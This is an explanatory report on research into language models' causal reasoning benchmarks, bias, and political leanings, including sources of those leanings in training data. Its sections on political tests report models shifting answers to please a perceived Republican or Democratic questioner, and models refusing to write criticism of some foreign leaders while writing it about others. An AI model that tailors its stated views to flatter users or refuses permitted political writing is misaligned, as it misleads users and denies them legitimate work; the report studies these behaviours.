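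Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, tried to separate reasoning from recall. Their test, Corr2Cause, contains more than 200,000 questions about variables named only by letters. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved, then A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement would make them correlate with each other. If instead A and B do correlate with each other, but not among cases with the same value of C, then C may cause both, or one may cause the other through C, so it doesn't follow that C causes A.

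GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both rejecting valid conclusions and accepting invalid ones. Random guessing scored 20. Another model scored 95 after training on the questions, but its score fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the conclusions, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut.

These results describe the models of 2023. In 2024, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues improved the results of five models by taking them step by step through a standard method for finding causes (*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*). *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) covers the same test with DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reports that they have an edge over conventional models. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that such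 models are no longer mere parrots, because they gain information from their own earlier sentences.

### Can current models answer causal questions?

A high score on an old test proves little if the answers were in the training data, so several researchers now generate new questions by computer. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) starts each case from a hidden, invented causal model. A program uses it to produce a table of data, and a language model writes a story to go with the table. In one case, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly according to how easily water drains through their soil. Drainage also affects erosion but hasn't been measured, so simply comparing erosion in irrigated and dry fields would mix up the effects of irrigation and drainage.

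Leban and colleagues gave twelve models two exams, the first modelled on real datasets and the second harder. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1 per cent of the tasks with a plain right or wrong answer on the first exam and 90.4 per cent on the second. Every model could work out from the story what caused what. They differed more in recognising when the data could not answer the question, just as the pneumonia records could not show how many patients with asthma would have died at home. GPT-6 Astra was the best at recognising such questions on the first exam. Some models that got nearly all the answerable questions right still answered about half of the unanswerable ones. All the models tended to be overconfident about their numerical estimates.

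Even when the questions are new, a model may be able to answer them with a shortcut. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLadder, a widely used 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes. Current reasoning models often get more than 90 per cent of them right. But many of the questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer in CLadder, though it would have given the wrong one for asthma and pneumonia. A simple classifier that used only superficial features of the questions answered 87 per cent of them correctly.

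Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, both of which are needed to answer the questions properly. The accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted numbers needed for the calculation, the models still did 11 to 21 points better than chance. In one question, removing the word "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

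Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions online. Their experiments show that a model can pass this test without reasoning about causes. The experiments are weaker evidence that the models never reason about causes, because a model that reasons when it has the facts and guesses well when it doesn't would also keep much of its accuracy after the deletions.

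The leading models also scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent on CounterBench, a similar test from other researchers, where guessing would score about 50. This poor result is hard to interpret because the simple classifier trained on CLadder scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench without understanding causes. CausalDS avoids CLadder's fixed templates, and changing the stories and variable names had little effect on its results. But its generator is also public, so future models could learn its patterns.

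### Can they find causes by experiment?

Other tests make a model collect the evidence itself. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), a model has a budget for observations and experiments and must find the direct causes of an outcome. The variables have random strings for names, so the model cannot rely on prior knowledge about them. GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in every case in one set. Two other models that ran controlled experiments without being told to found them in 60 and 53 per cent of cases.

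Most mistakes came from badly designed experiments. If X affects Y only by changing Z, an experiment that changes X and lets Z vary will make X look like a direct cause of Y. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when Liu and colleagues gave it results from experiments that held the other variables fixed, but in 9 when the experiments let them vary. A written five-step procedure got three other models to run controlled experiments, but they still did worse than GPT-6 Astra did without it.

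GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only recite causal facts, because no text could have contained the facts in this case. Applying the method of controlled experiments correctly to an unfamiliar system is a large part of what people mean by causal reasoning. A sceptic could object that the model was reciting the method, but science students also learn it from books.

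The same model did much worse on a messier task. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates failing systems such as greenhouses and hospital wards, each with about 25 controls. The names are realistic, but a program assigns each control's effect at random, so ordinary knowledge is an unreliable guide. Causes may be hidden, records may be selective, and a remedy may work only at the right dose. A model gets 15 experiments to find a remedy and explain the failure. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at both in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent.

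When only the remedies were counted, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 53 per cent of cases, barely more than a simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them, which succeeded in 51 per cent. This was partly because the models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, while the script kept all its data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the whole conversation, its rate of full success rose to 56 per cent, from 41 per cent in its first run. Many models did well in a separate part of the test where Chen and colleagues told them which causal question to answer, so deciding what to investigate was often harder than answering.

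*CausalGame* (2026) reports that all 30 models it tested fell well short of the best possible survival rate in games with hidden causes and misleading measurements. More computing power for reasoning did not consistently help. Some models survived by trial and error but could not explain why. Current models can therefore reason about causes in some settings, and the best can do it very well, but their success on tidy problems is a poor guide to how they will handle messy ones like these games.

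### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt approached the question from the other direction. They did not test any language model, but proved that an agent that adapts well enough to changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. An agent's regret is a measure of how far it falls short of its goal:

regret = expected result of the best possible decisions − expected result of the agent's decisions

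The hiring example from the previous section shows how the proof works. Ninety per cent of applicants with training succeed in the job, and 30 per cent of those without it. Suppose that hiring pays off only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent, and that the agent knows nothing about the individual applicants. A researcher now tells it that a lottery will give a share *q* of all applicants the training and leave the rest without it. The chance of success becomes

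0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*)

This reaches 60 per cent at *q* = 0.5, so an agent with no regret starts hiring at that point. In a second hypothetical change, a share *r* of applicants get the training and everyone else is certain to fail. The chance of success is then 0.9*r*, and the agent starts hiring at *r* = 2/3.

Someone who knows the gain and cost of hiring can work out the effect of training from the agent's decisions alone. From the second switching point, they can calculate that training leads to success in 0.6 ÷ 2/3 = 90 per cent of cases. They can then use the first to calculate that 30 per cent of people without training succeed. If persistence caused both training and success, and the training itself did nothing, changing *q* would never change the best decision. The agent's decisions therefore reveal what training causes, as well as what it correlates with.

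Richens and Everitt prove this for almost any number of variables and causal links. If an agent's regret stays small under all such changes, an observer can reconstruct a causal model from its decisions, and the errors in this model shrink to zero as the regret does. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The agent must cope with a very large set of changes, covering every variable that influences the result, though it may know in advance what has changed.
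- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about it.
- The agent's decision must not itself affect the parts of the environment that determine the result.
- The environment must not contain rare coincidences that hide a cause, such as a variable that changes how much a result varies but never its average.

The third assumption excludes the hospital's decision about whom to send home, because being at home affects a patient's chance of survival. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up that, judging by its title, extends the work to decisions of this kind.

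The theorem can't be applied to a particular chatbot until somebody shows that it adapts this well. A language model that copes with a few changes may have learned a few causal relations, but one that fails under many changes does not meet the theorem's condition. "Learned a causal model" means that the system's decisions, taken together, carry the same information as a causal model, not that the system contains a diagram that it uses. Training may also fail to provide that information, as training on the pneumonia records would.

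### Does better reasoning mean fewer stereotypes?

Causal reasoning could reduce bias in the hiring example, but only if the program had data on who had been trained. If the CVs do not mention training, even a perfect causal reasoner designed only for accuracy will use an applicant's group to guess whether they were trained. It will then treat two equally trained people from different groups differently, even with a correct model of why the groups differ.

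The closest evidence is about reasoning in general. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that answer in the standard way with models that reason first, on stereotypes such as the association of race with guilt. Reasoning reduced the average bias score by 0.408 for Claude models and also reduced it considerably for GPT models. The changes for Llama models (a reduction of 0.001) and Gemini models were too small to distinguish from chance. So the benefit depends heavily on the model, and the comparison doesn't show that reasoning about causes in particular produced it.

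Reasoning can also make a model's bias worse. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) used BBQ, a set of test questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions do not give enough information to answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. In one example, R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, brought a stereotype into its reasoning and answered wrongly. Yet turning reasoning off lowered the models' performance. Picking a person when the facts do not point to anyone is much like the mistake in CausalDS, where models estimated effects that the data could not reveal. It would be interesting to know whether models that improve at one also improve at the other.

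None of these studies measures both causal reasoning and social bias in the same models, so they don't show whether better causal reasoning makes decisions less stereotyped. Researchers could test this directly by giving several models the same CVs under different names, with and without the facts that determine success in the job, and checking whether the models that reason better about causes are less influenced by the names.

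The causal tests cannot fill this gap, partly because their designers took care to prevent recall. They used random strings as names so that a model could not rely on what it had read, but stereotypes depend on what names and groups mean to people. A model that correctly dismisses "qzv" as a cause might not dismiss "sex" on the same data. Clarke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Du and colleagues, who found that models' causal conclusions changed with the words used as labels.

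Some cases in *ACED* come closer to a question of fairness, because a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and the model must find a measurable sign that tells them apart. No model solved more than 6 per cent of these cases. But the cases also contained a second, unrelated cause that needed its own remedy, and Claude Opus 5.5 missed it all three times it worked out exactly whom to treat. The low score therefore does not show that models cannot notice when a treatment harms a minority. Chen and colleagues also warn against taking success in their simulations as a sign that a model is ready for real decisions where people disagree about fairness.

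### The same knowledge can serve opposite goals

Richens and Everitt also prove that someone with a complete causal model of an environment can work out the best decisions for any goal that depends on the things in it. They present this as an advantage because an agent that has learned such a model for one task can use it for others without new data. The result also means that the model does not determine which goal to pursue.

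A bank that knew exactly which loans would push which borrowers into hardship could use this knowledge to offer those people smaller loans, or to find the customers who would pay the most in late fees.

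## Do language models lean politically?

Researchers try to measure a language model's political leaning from what it writes, because even a complete understanding of what causes a leaning would not show which political goals the model's answers favour. They mostly use four methods: they have the model fill in a questionnaire, ask it to write about political issues, show its answers to readers who judge the slant, or send it requests that differ in one detail, such as which leader to criticise.

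Most models lean left by American standards when they have no information about who is asking. But in a Swedish test in 2026, five of six models scored near the centre. In an American test, six models that had leaned left moved to the right of centre when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican.

### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about the economy and society. Researchers tell the model to choose one of four answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and treat a score of zero as neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave the test to six models and scored their answers from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.42, and the other five scored between −1.10 and −1.23.

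The test is unbalanced in a way that strengthens this result. Törnberg and Schimmel classed 36 of the statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so someone who mildly agreed with everything would score (36 − 20)/62, or about 0.26, to the right. They found that models, like people, tend to agree with statements, yet all six models scored on the left.

A score near zero would have been harder to interpret, because a model that answered at random would average about zero, and so would one that was far left on half the topics and far right on the rest. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesizes that the smallest models often score near the centre because their answers hardly depend on what the statements mean.

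Researchers can also compare a model's answers with those of real voters, which saves them from having to decide which answers are left-wing. Törnberg and Schimmel did this with 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center. Suppose a question has four answers in order, and the model always picks the first. Democrats divide 50, 30, 20 and 0 per cent among the four answers, and Republicans 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. To match the model, Democrats would have to move by an average of

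(0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) = 0.7 steps

and Republicans by an average of

(0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) = 2.0 steps

so on this question the model is closer to the Democrats. A neutral model, by this measure, would be closer to each party on half of the questions. The six models were closer to the Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent of all the questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

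### When a Republican asks

Critics usually object that models' answers to these tests are unstable. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that the answers change depending on how researchers word and frame the questions, so a precise score may reflect one particular wording.

Törnberg and Schimmel asked models the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, changing only who seemed to be asking. Some runs began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat". The table gives the range across the six models.

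| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models also moved to the right of centre for the Republican. GPT-4o moved rightward, from −1.12 to −0.50, but stayed left of centre.

Törnberg and Schimmel explain this by sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give users the answers they seem to want. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. Even when the questioner had not introduced themselves, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time. When asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. On this account, the usual tests find a left-wing leaning partly because the models answer as if the tester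 were on the left.

The leaning can't be explained entirely by the models answering as if they were talking to an academic. When the person asking claimed to be an ordinary American or a retiree filling in a survey, the answers moved to the right by less than a tenth as much as they did for the Republican.

The Republican's sentence is also ambiguous, because a model could read it as an instruction to answer *as* a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think instructions are not the main reason for the shift. The models that had leaned furthest left moved furthest right, and they argue that models with firm convictions should have resisted. But if all the models had followed an instruction and ended up in roughly the same place, those that started furthest left would also have moved furthest. The experiment does show that a score from a single prompt is a poor guide to how a chatbot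 will answer a user it knows is a Republican.

### One side or both?

Someone who asks a chatbot about the death penalty usually gets several paragraphs rather than a multiple-choice answer. The Washington Post put political questions to six models and counted how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both (*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*, 24 June 2026).

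According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 per cent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, and just one answer contained only right-leaning ones. The share with only left-leaning arguments was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 per cent for Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI. It was 50 per cent even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers. Judging by the percentages, each model seems to have given about thirty answers, so a few different answers could reorder the models in the middle but would not close the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

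An answer is neutral by this standard if it gives arguments from both sides, even when many people would think only one side has a case. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer would put facts or basic rights in doubt. That is a fair reason not to count every one-sided answer as a fault, but GPT-5.5 also supported higher taxes on the wealthy, and no scientific finding settles how much they should pay.

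### What readers notice

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, had the public judge whether language models' answers were politically slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to rate the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). In total, 10,007 people gave 180,126 ratings, comparing answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

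On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. This agreement is the study's best evidence, because if people just called anything they disagreed with slanted, Democrats should have seen little slant.

People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral. The researchers repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025. In *AI's Political Architecture*, on the site freesystems, Hall reports that Grok then came out as the most left-leaning and that all the major models except Gemini leaned noticeably left.

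On the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. People rated this answer as left-leaning, Gemini's as neutral and Amazon Nova's as fairly right-leaning.

The obvious weakness of this method is that readers who have the facts wrong may find an accurate answer slanted or a false one balanced. Hall accepts this and says some matters of fact or principle may be more important than whether people see a slant. The ratings also apply only to American readers.

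### Essays for a Swedish election

The largest of the recent tests is also the closest to what people use chatbots for. Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models writing tasks in Swedish. They used 107 political issues, most of them from voting advice applications, which are online quizzes that match voters with parties. They combined each issue with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech, a blog post or a letter to an editor. Each task came in a neutral version, one that asked for arguments in favour and one that asked for arguments against, so there were

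107 issues × 77 tasks × 3 versions = 24,717 requests per model

or 148,302 in total.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text. A text that gave only arguments for a proposal scored 2, one mostly in favour 1, a balanced one 0, one mostly against −1, and one entirely against −2. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. It also refused three times, which did not count. Its position was therefore

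(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

while the other five models averaged +0.83.

The parties' own positions on 97 of the issues ranged from −2 to +2, so Bruinsma and colleagues could calculate each model's average distance from each party. The table gives the distances for four of the eight parties, from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
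|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma generally places the six models near the centre of Swedish politics. All six were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. But the differences were small, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

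This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, partly because of how the distance is calculated. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would score 0 on every issue, and its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions, between 1 and 2. It would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever those positions were. All the distances in the table are also between 1 and 2.

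The wording of the requests is another problem. The paper's example of a neutral request asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments for one side. This may help explain why no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first proposal is progressive and the second conservative. That looks more like going along with the wording than holding a centrist opinion. A model that does this for both left-wing and right-wing proposals will end up a moderate distance from everyone.

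Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all six received the same requests. Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health care and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It was also more supportive than the others of banning burqas in public, deporting people for minor offences and sending children to prison. Grok took the conservative side on both proposals about legal gender, and a tendency to go along with the wording cannot explain that.

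Bruinsma and colleagues have not yet finished checking the classifications against human judgements. This matters because Hall reports that language models often rate political slant differently than ordinary Americans do. However, telling whether a text argues for or against a proposal is presumably easier than judging how slanted it is.

### The same request about different leaders

A model can also treat political actors unequally without favouring the left or the right. Researchers can test for this by changing only the target of a request.

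For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked ten models to write material such as protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that the models refused 14 per cent of the requests about countries that protect free speech and 34 per cent of those about repressive ones, as ranked by Freedom House. Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to do so against the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the leader of China, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

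Here, neutrality would mean refusing equally often whoever the target was. Paired requests let researchers test this without deciding what a balanced poem about a king would look like. But unequal refusal rates don't explain why the difference exists. A company might want to protect users who could go to prison for a flyer, or it might never have intended the difference. The Oversight Board says that in either case users may suffer restrictions on their speech "by proxy", since someone in London who wants a flyer about the Thai king faces a restriction similar to Thai law.

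Left-right tests would miss this. A model could give both sides of every American dispute and still be much more willing to criticise an elected president than a dictator.

### Where is the middle?

The results for three companies depend heavily on how political lean is measured. The tests used different versions of each company's models, so some of the differences may be real changes between versions.

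| Test | What counts as neutral | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test, by Törnberg and Schimmel | A score of 0 | −1.10 to −1.18 (GPT-5) | −1.23 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Not tested |
| Readers' ratings in 2025, described by Harrison | Readers see no slant | Most left-leaning | Least slanted | Second most left-leaning |
| The Washington Post's questions, reported by The Decoder | Arguments from both sides | 80% only left-leaning | 7% only left-leaning | 40% only left-leaning |
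| Swedish writing tasks, by Bruinsma and colleagues | A balanced text | Most texts balanced on 77 of 107 issues | On 43 issues | On 9 issues |

Gemini leaned about as far left as any model when it had to choose an answer, but it was the most balanced when it could write freely for Americans. OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test but, within two months, wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish one. In both cases, one result did not predict the other. Anyone who writes that a chatbot "leans left" therefore needs to state the task and how the testers scored it.

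The political centre also differs between countries. For example, suppose a scale for public spending runs from 0 (the state pays for nearly everything) to 10 (it pays for nearly nothing). If the Democrats were at 4 and the Republicans at 9, the American midpoint would be 6.5. If Swedish parties ranged from 1 to 7, their midpoint would be 4. A model at 4 would then be in the centre in Sweden but level with the Democrats in the United States, even though it gave the same answers in both countries.

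Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier American study with a similar design found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the Swedish result differs because Sweden as a whole is further left on matters such as tax and welfare. The questions differ too. Supporting public health insurance for everyone counts as left-wing in the United States. Swedes already have tax-funded health care, and the Swedish test asked whether the national government should take over running it. The death penalty, which people often use to test models in America, was not among the 107 Swedish issues.

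Even within one country, the political middle can be defined in several ways. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so a model that followed majority opinion would support it, while one that aimed for balance would give both sides. A position halfway between the parties might match neither of these approaches. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports on a narrower kind of neutrality, not telling people how to vote. Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. But a chatbot that never recommends a party could still give only one side's arguments on every issue.

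A single left-right scale may also be too simple. The Swedish Social Democrats are left-wing on the economy but have moved right on crime and defence, so a model that agreed with them on everything would look centrist on average without being moderate on each issue. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a Danish team avoided this problem by placing models' answers on separate scales for economic policy and for freedom and authority.

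A model's lean can also change because the political centre moves. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that of seven chatbots given political quizzes, all but Grok had changed little in response to the shift in Washington's politics. If both parties move to the right, a model whose answers stay the same will be further left of centre.

Models differ politically both between countries and within them. American models vary in how progressive their values are, and some Chinese models have a more international outlook than others. AI systems therefore don't share a single political position, although most of the popular models lean in the same direction by American standards.

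### Does a consistent leaning amount to an ideology?

Leaning left on many topics is evidence of an ideology only if the positions fit together, as they do to some extent in several models. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left on three different questionnaires, and most strongly on the questions that divide the parties most. GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty and for public health insurance and higher taxes on the rich, a common combination among American progressives.

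Grok fits the pattern less well. In the Post's test, it gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones, but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights. In Sweden, it was clearly to the right of the other models on migration, crime and gender, but as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates. A model, like a voter, can hold strong positions that cancel out in an average score.

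Models change their answers depending on who is asking, which is the main reason to doubt that they hold an ideology the way a committed partisan does. People also adapt what they say to an interviewer, but few socialists would give conservative answers to most questions just because a Republican asked. The models in the Swedish test also argued against a proposal at least 97 per cent of the time when told to, but this is weaker evidence, because a speechwriter can do the same without giving up any convictions.

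The change shows that the models have learned which political positions go together, since a mention of the Republican Party was enough to move their answers on many unrelated issues in the same direction. A language model can therefore express several ideologies. In most of the popular models, the default is moderately left-wing by American standards.

If that default worked like a person's convictions, it might also affect tasks in which nobody asks for an opinion. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models judge the political slant of news articles. The models often classed neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas a left-wing reader might be expected to find them too conservative. They also recognised only 19.2 per cent of far-left articles and 2 per cent of far-right ones. The difference could reflect a political leaning, but the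 models may simply be bad at the task, since they missed about four out of five far-left articles too.

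## Where do a language model's leanings come from?

Unbalanced training text can skew a model's output. When "he" outnumbers "she" in the text, for example, a translation program that always picks the likelier word never writes "she". Language models also learn from more left-wing than right-wing writing, but that imbalance doesn't fully explain why they lean left. If it did, a model would lean left as soon as pretraining ended, before anyone had rated its answers or written rules for it. Many models, however, show little measurable leaning until post-training.

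### The politics of the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined documents from the training data of three open models. They used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral.

| Training data | Purpose | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
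|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example replies | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse replies | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

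The true ratios may be higher, because in tests the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. The post-training data contained less political material, but that material leaned further left.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting quizzes. For each of eight issues, such as migration and welfare, they calculated

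stance of the text = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

and a similar score for each model. The average correlation between the two was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training as after it.

This is what the data argument predicts, but it is weak evidence that the text caused the leaning. The comparison covered only eight issues. The four pretraining collections were also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match another model's training text about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they found an association and that changing the data might not change the models in proportion.

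An earlier study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), found that BERT-family models were more socially conservative than GPT models. It suggested that BERT had learned more from older books and GPT more from the web, where writing tends to be more liberal. But the two families differ in other ways, and the study also mentions human feedback as a possible cause.

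### A base model can write for either side

A language model trained on unbalanced text does not have to favor the majority, because it can use the surrounding text to infer which side it should continue. In the cut-off example, the smaller group suffered because one cut-off had to serve everybody.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) shows this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. She gave 84 sentence openings to the base model, which had only been pretrained, and to the version Meta had post-trained to follow instructions. When the opening was "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the voice of that conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and limited government. When the opening was about the American Civil Liberties Union, the base model wrote "we" and defended prisoners' rights. It also called Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people"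 and Donald Trump's presidency "a disaster for the environment".

The imbalance should matter more when the context gives no clue. If Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 to 1 held for every question, a model that matched its training text would take the left-wing side about 64 per cent of the time in such cases, a noticeable leaning but far weaker than a committed partisan's. But if the model always gave its most likely answer, it would take the left-wing side every time, just as the translation program always wrote "he".

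### Before and after post-training

The most direct way to find out what post-training adds is to ask a model the same questions before and after it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did this with three models, using questions from a large survey of American voters. On its scale for 2022, self-described strong Democrats averaged about −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 were near the centre, while Llama 3.1 70B was already at −1.73. After post-training, all three were at around −2.75, a leftward shift of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama.

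Their positions also became more consistent. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but the post-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. If an ideology is a connected set of positions, much of that connection seems to come from post-training.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found a similar shift in all three families of open models they tested. But the base models' measured leanings were unstable. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the questions were asked one way and strongly right-wing when they were asked another way.

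This instability allows another explanation. A base model that does not follow the question will also score near the centre. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that post-training may therefore only make an existing leaning measurable. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model because its base version always chose whichever answer came first. Their other base models mostly gave the same answers when the order changed, so they were not answering at random. But they could still have been agreeing with statements regardless of content, which would also produce a mixture of positions.

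Other comparisons show smaller or different effects. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions and reversed the leaning on some. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), post-training mainly increased the share of neutral answers, from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 per cent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent for Qwen.

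Tam also found that post-training made answers more balanced. The post-trained Llama described the Heritage Foundation from the outside and listed arguments for and against abortion rights. However, Tam could still find a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguished Republican from Democratic language. She suggests that the left-wing leaning in other studies may come from tests that force a model to choose. That may be true of the small model she tested, but it cannot explain why several popular chatbots gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test, which allowed open-ended answers.

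A before-and-after comparison also does not show what in post-training caused a shift. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) often changed models' political scores significantly, whatever the examples were about. So a shift to the left need not mean that the examples or the raters were left-wing.

### Which country was in the right?

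The data argument explains national loyalties less well. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven pairs of base and post-trained models about invented disputes. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less, and they also swapped the countries' roles. This kept a model from appearing to favour a country just because it preferred the first answer or sympathised with defenders.

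Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did not simply inherit the views in its training text. Its base version was close to neutral towards China, even though Bladon and Bent say the model had learned mostly from Chinese text. After post-training, it favoured China with odds of about 18 to 1.

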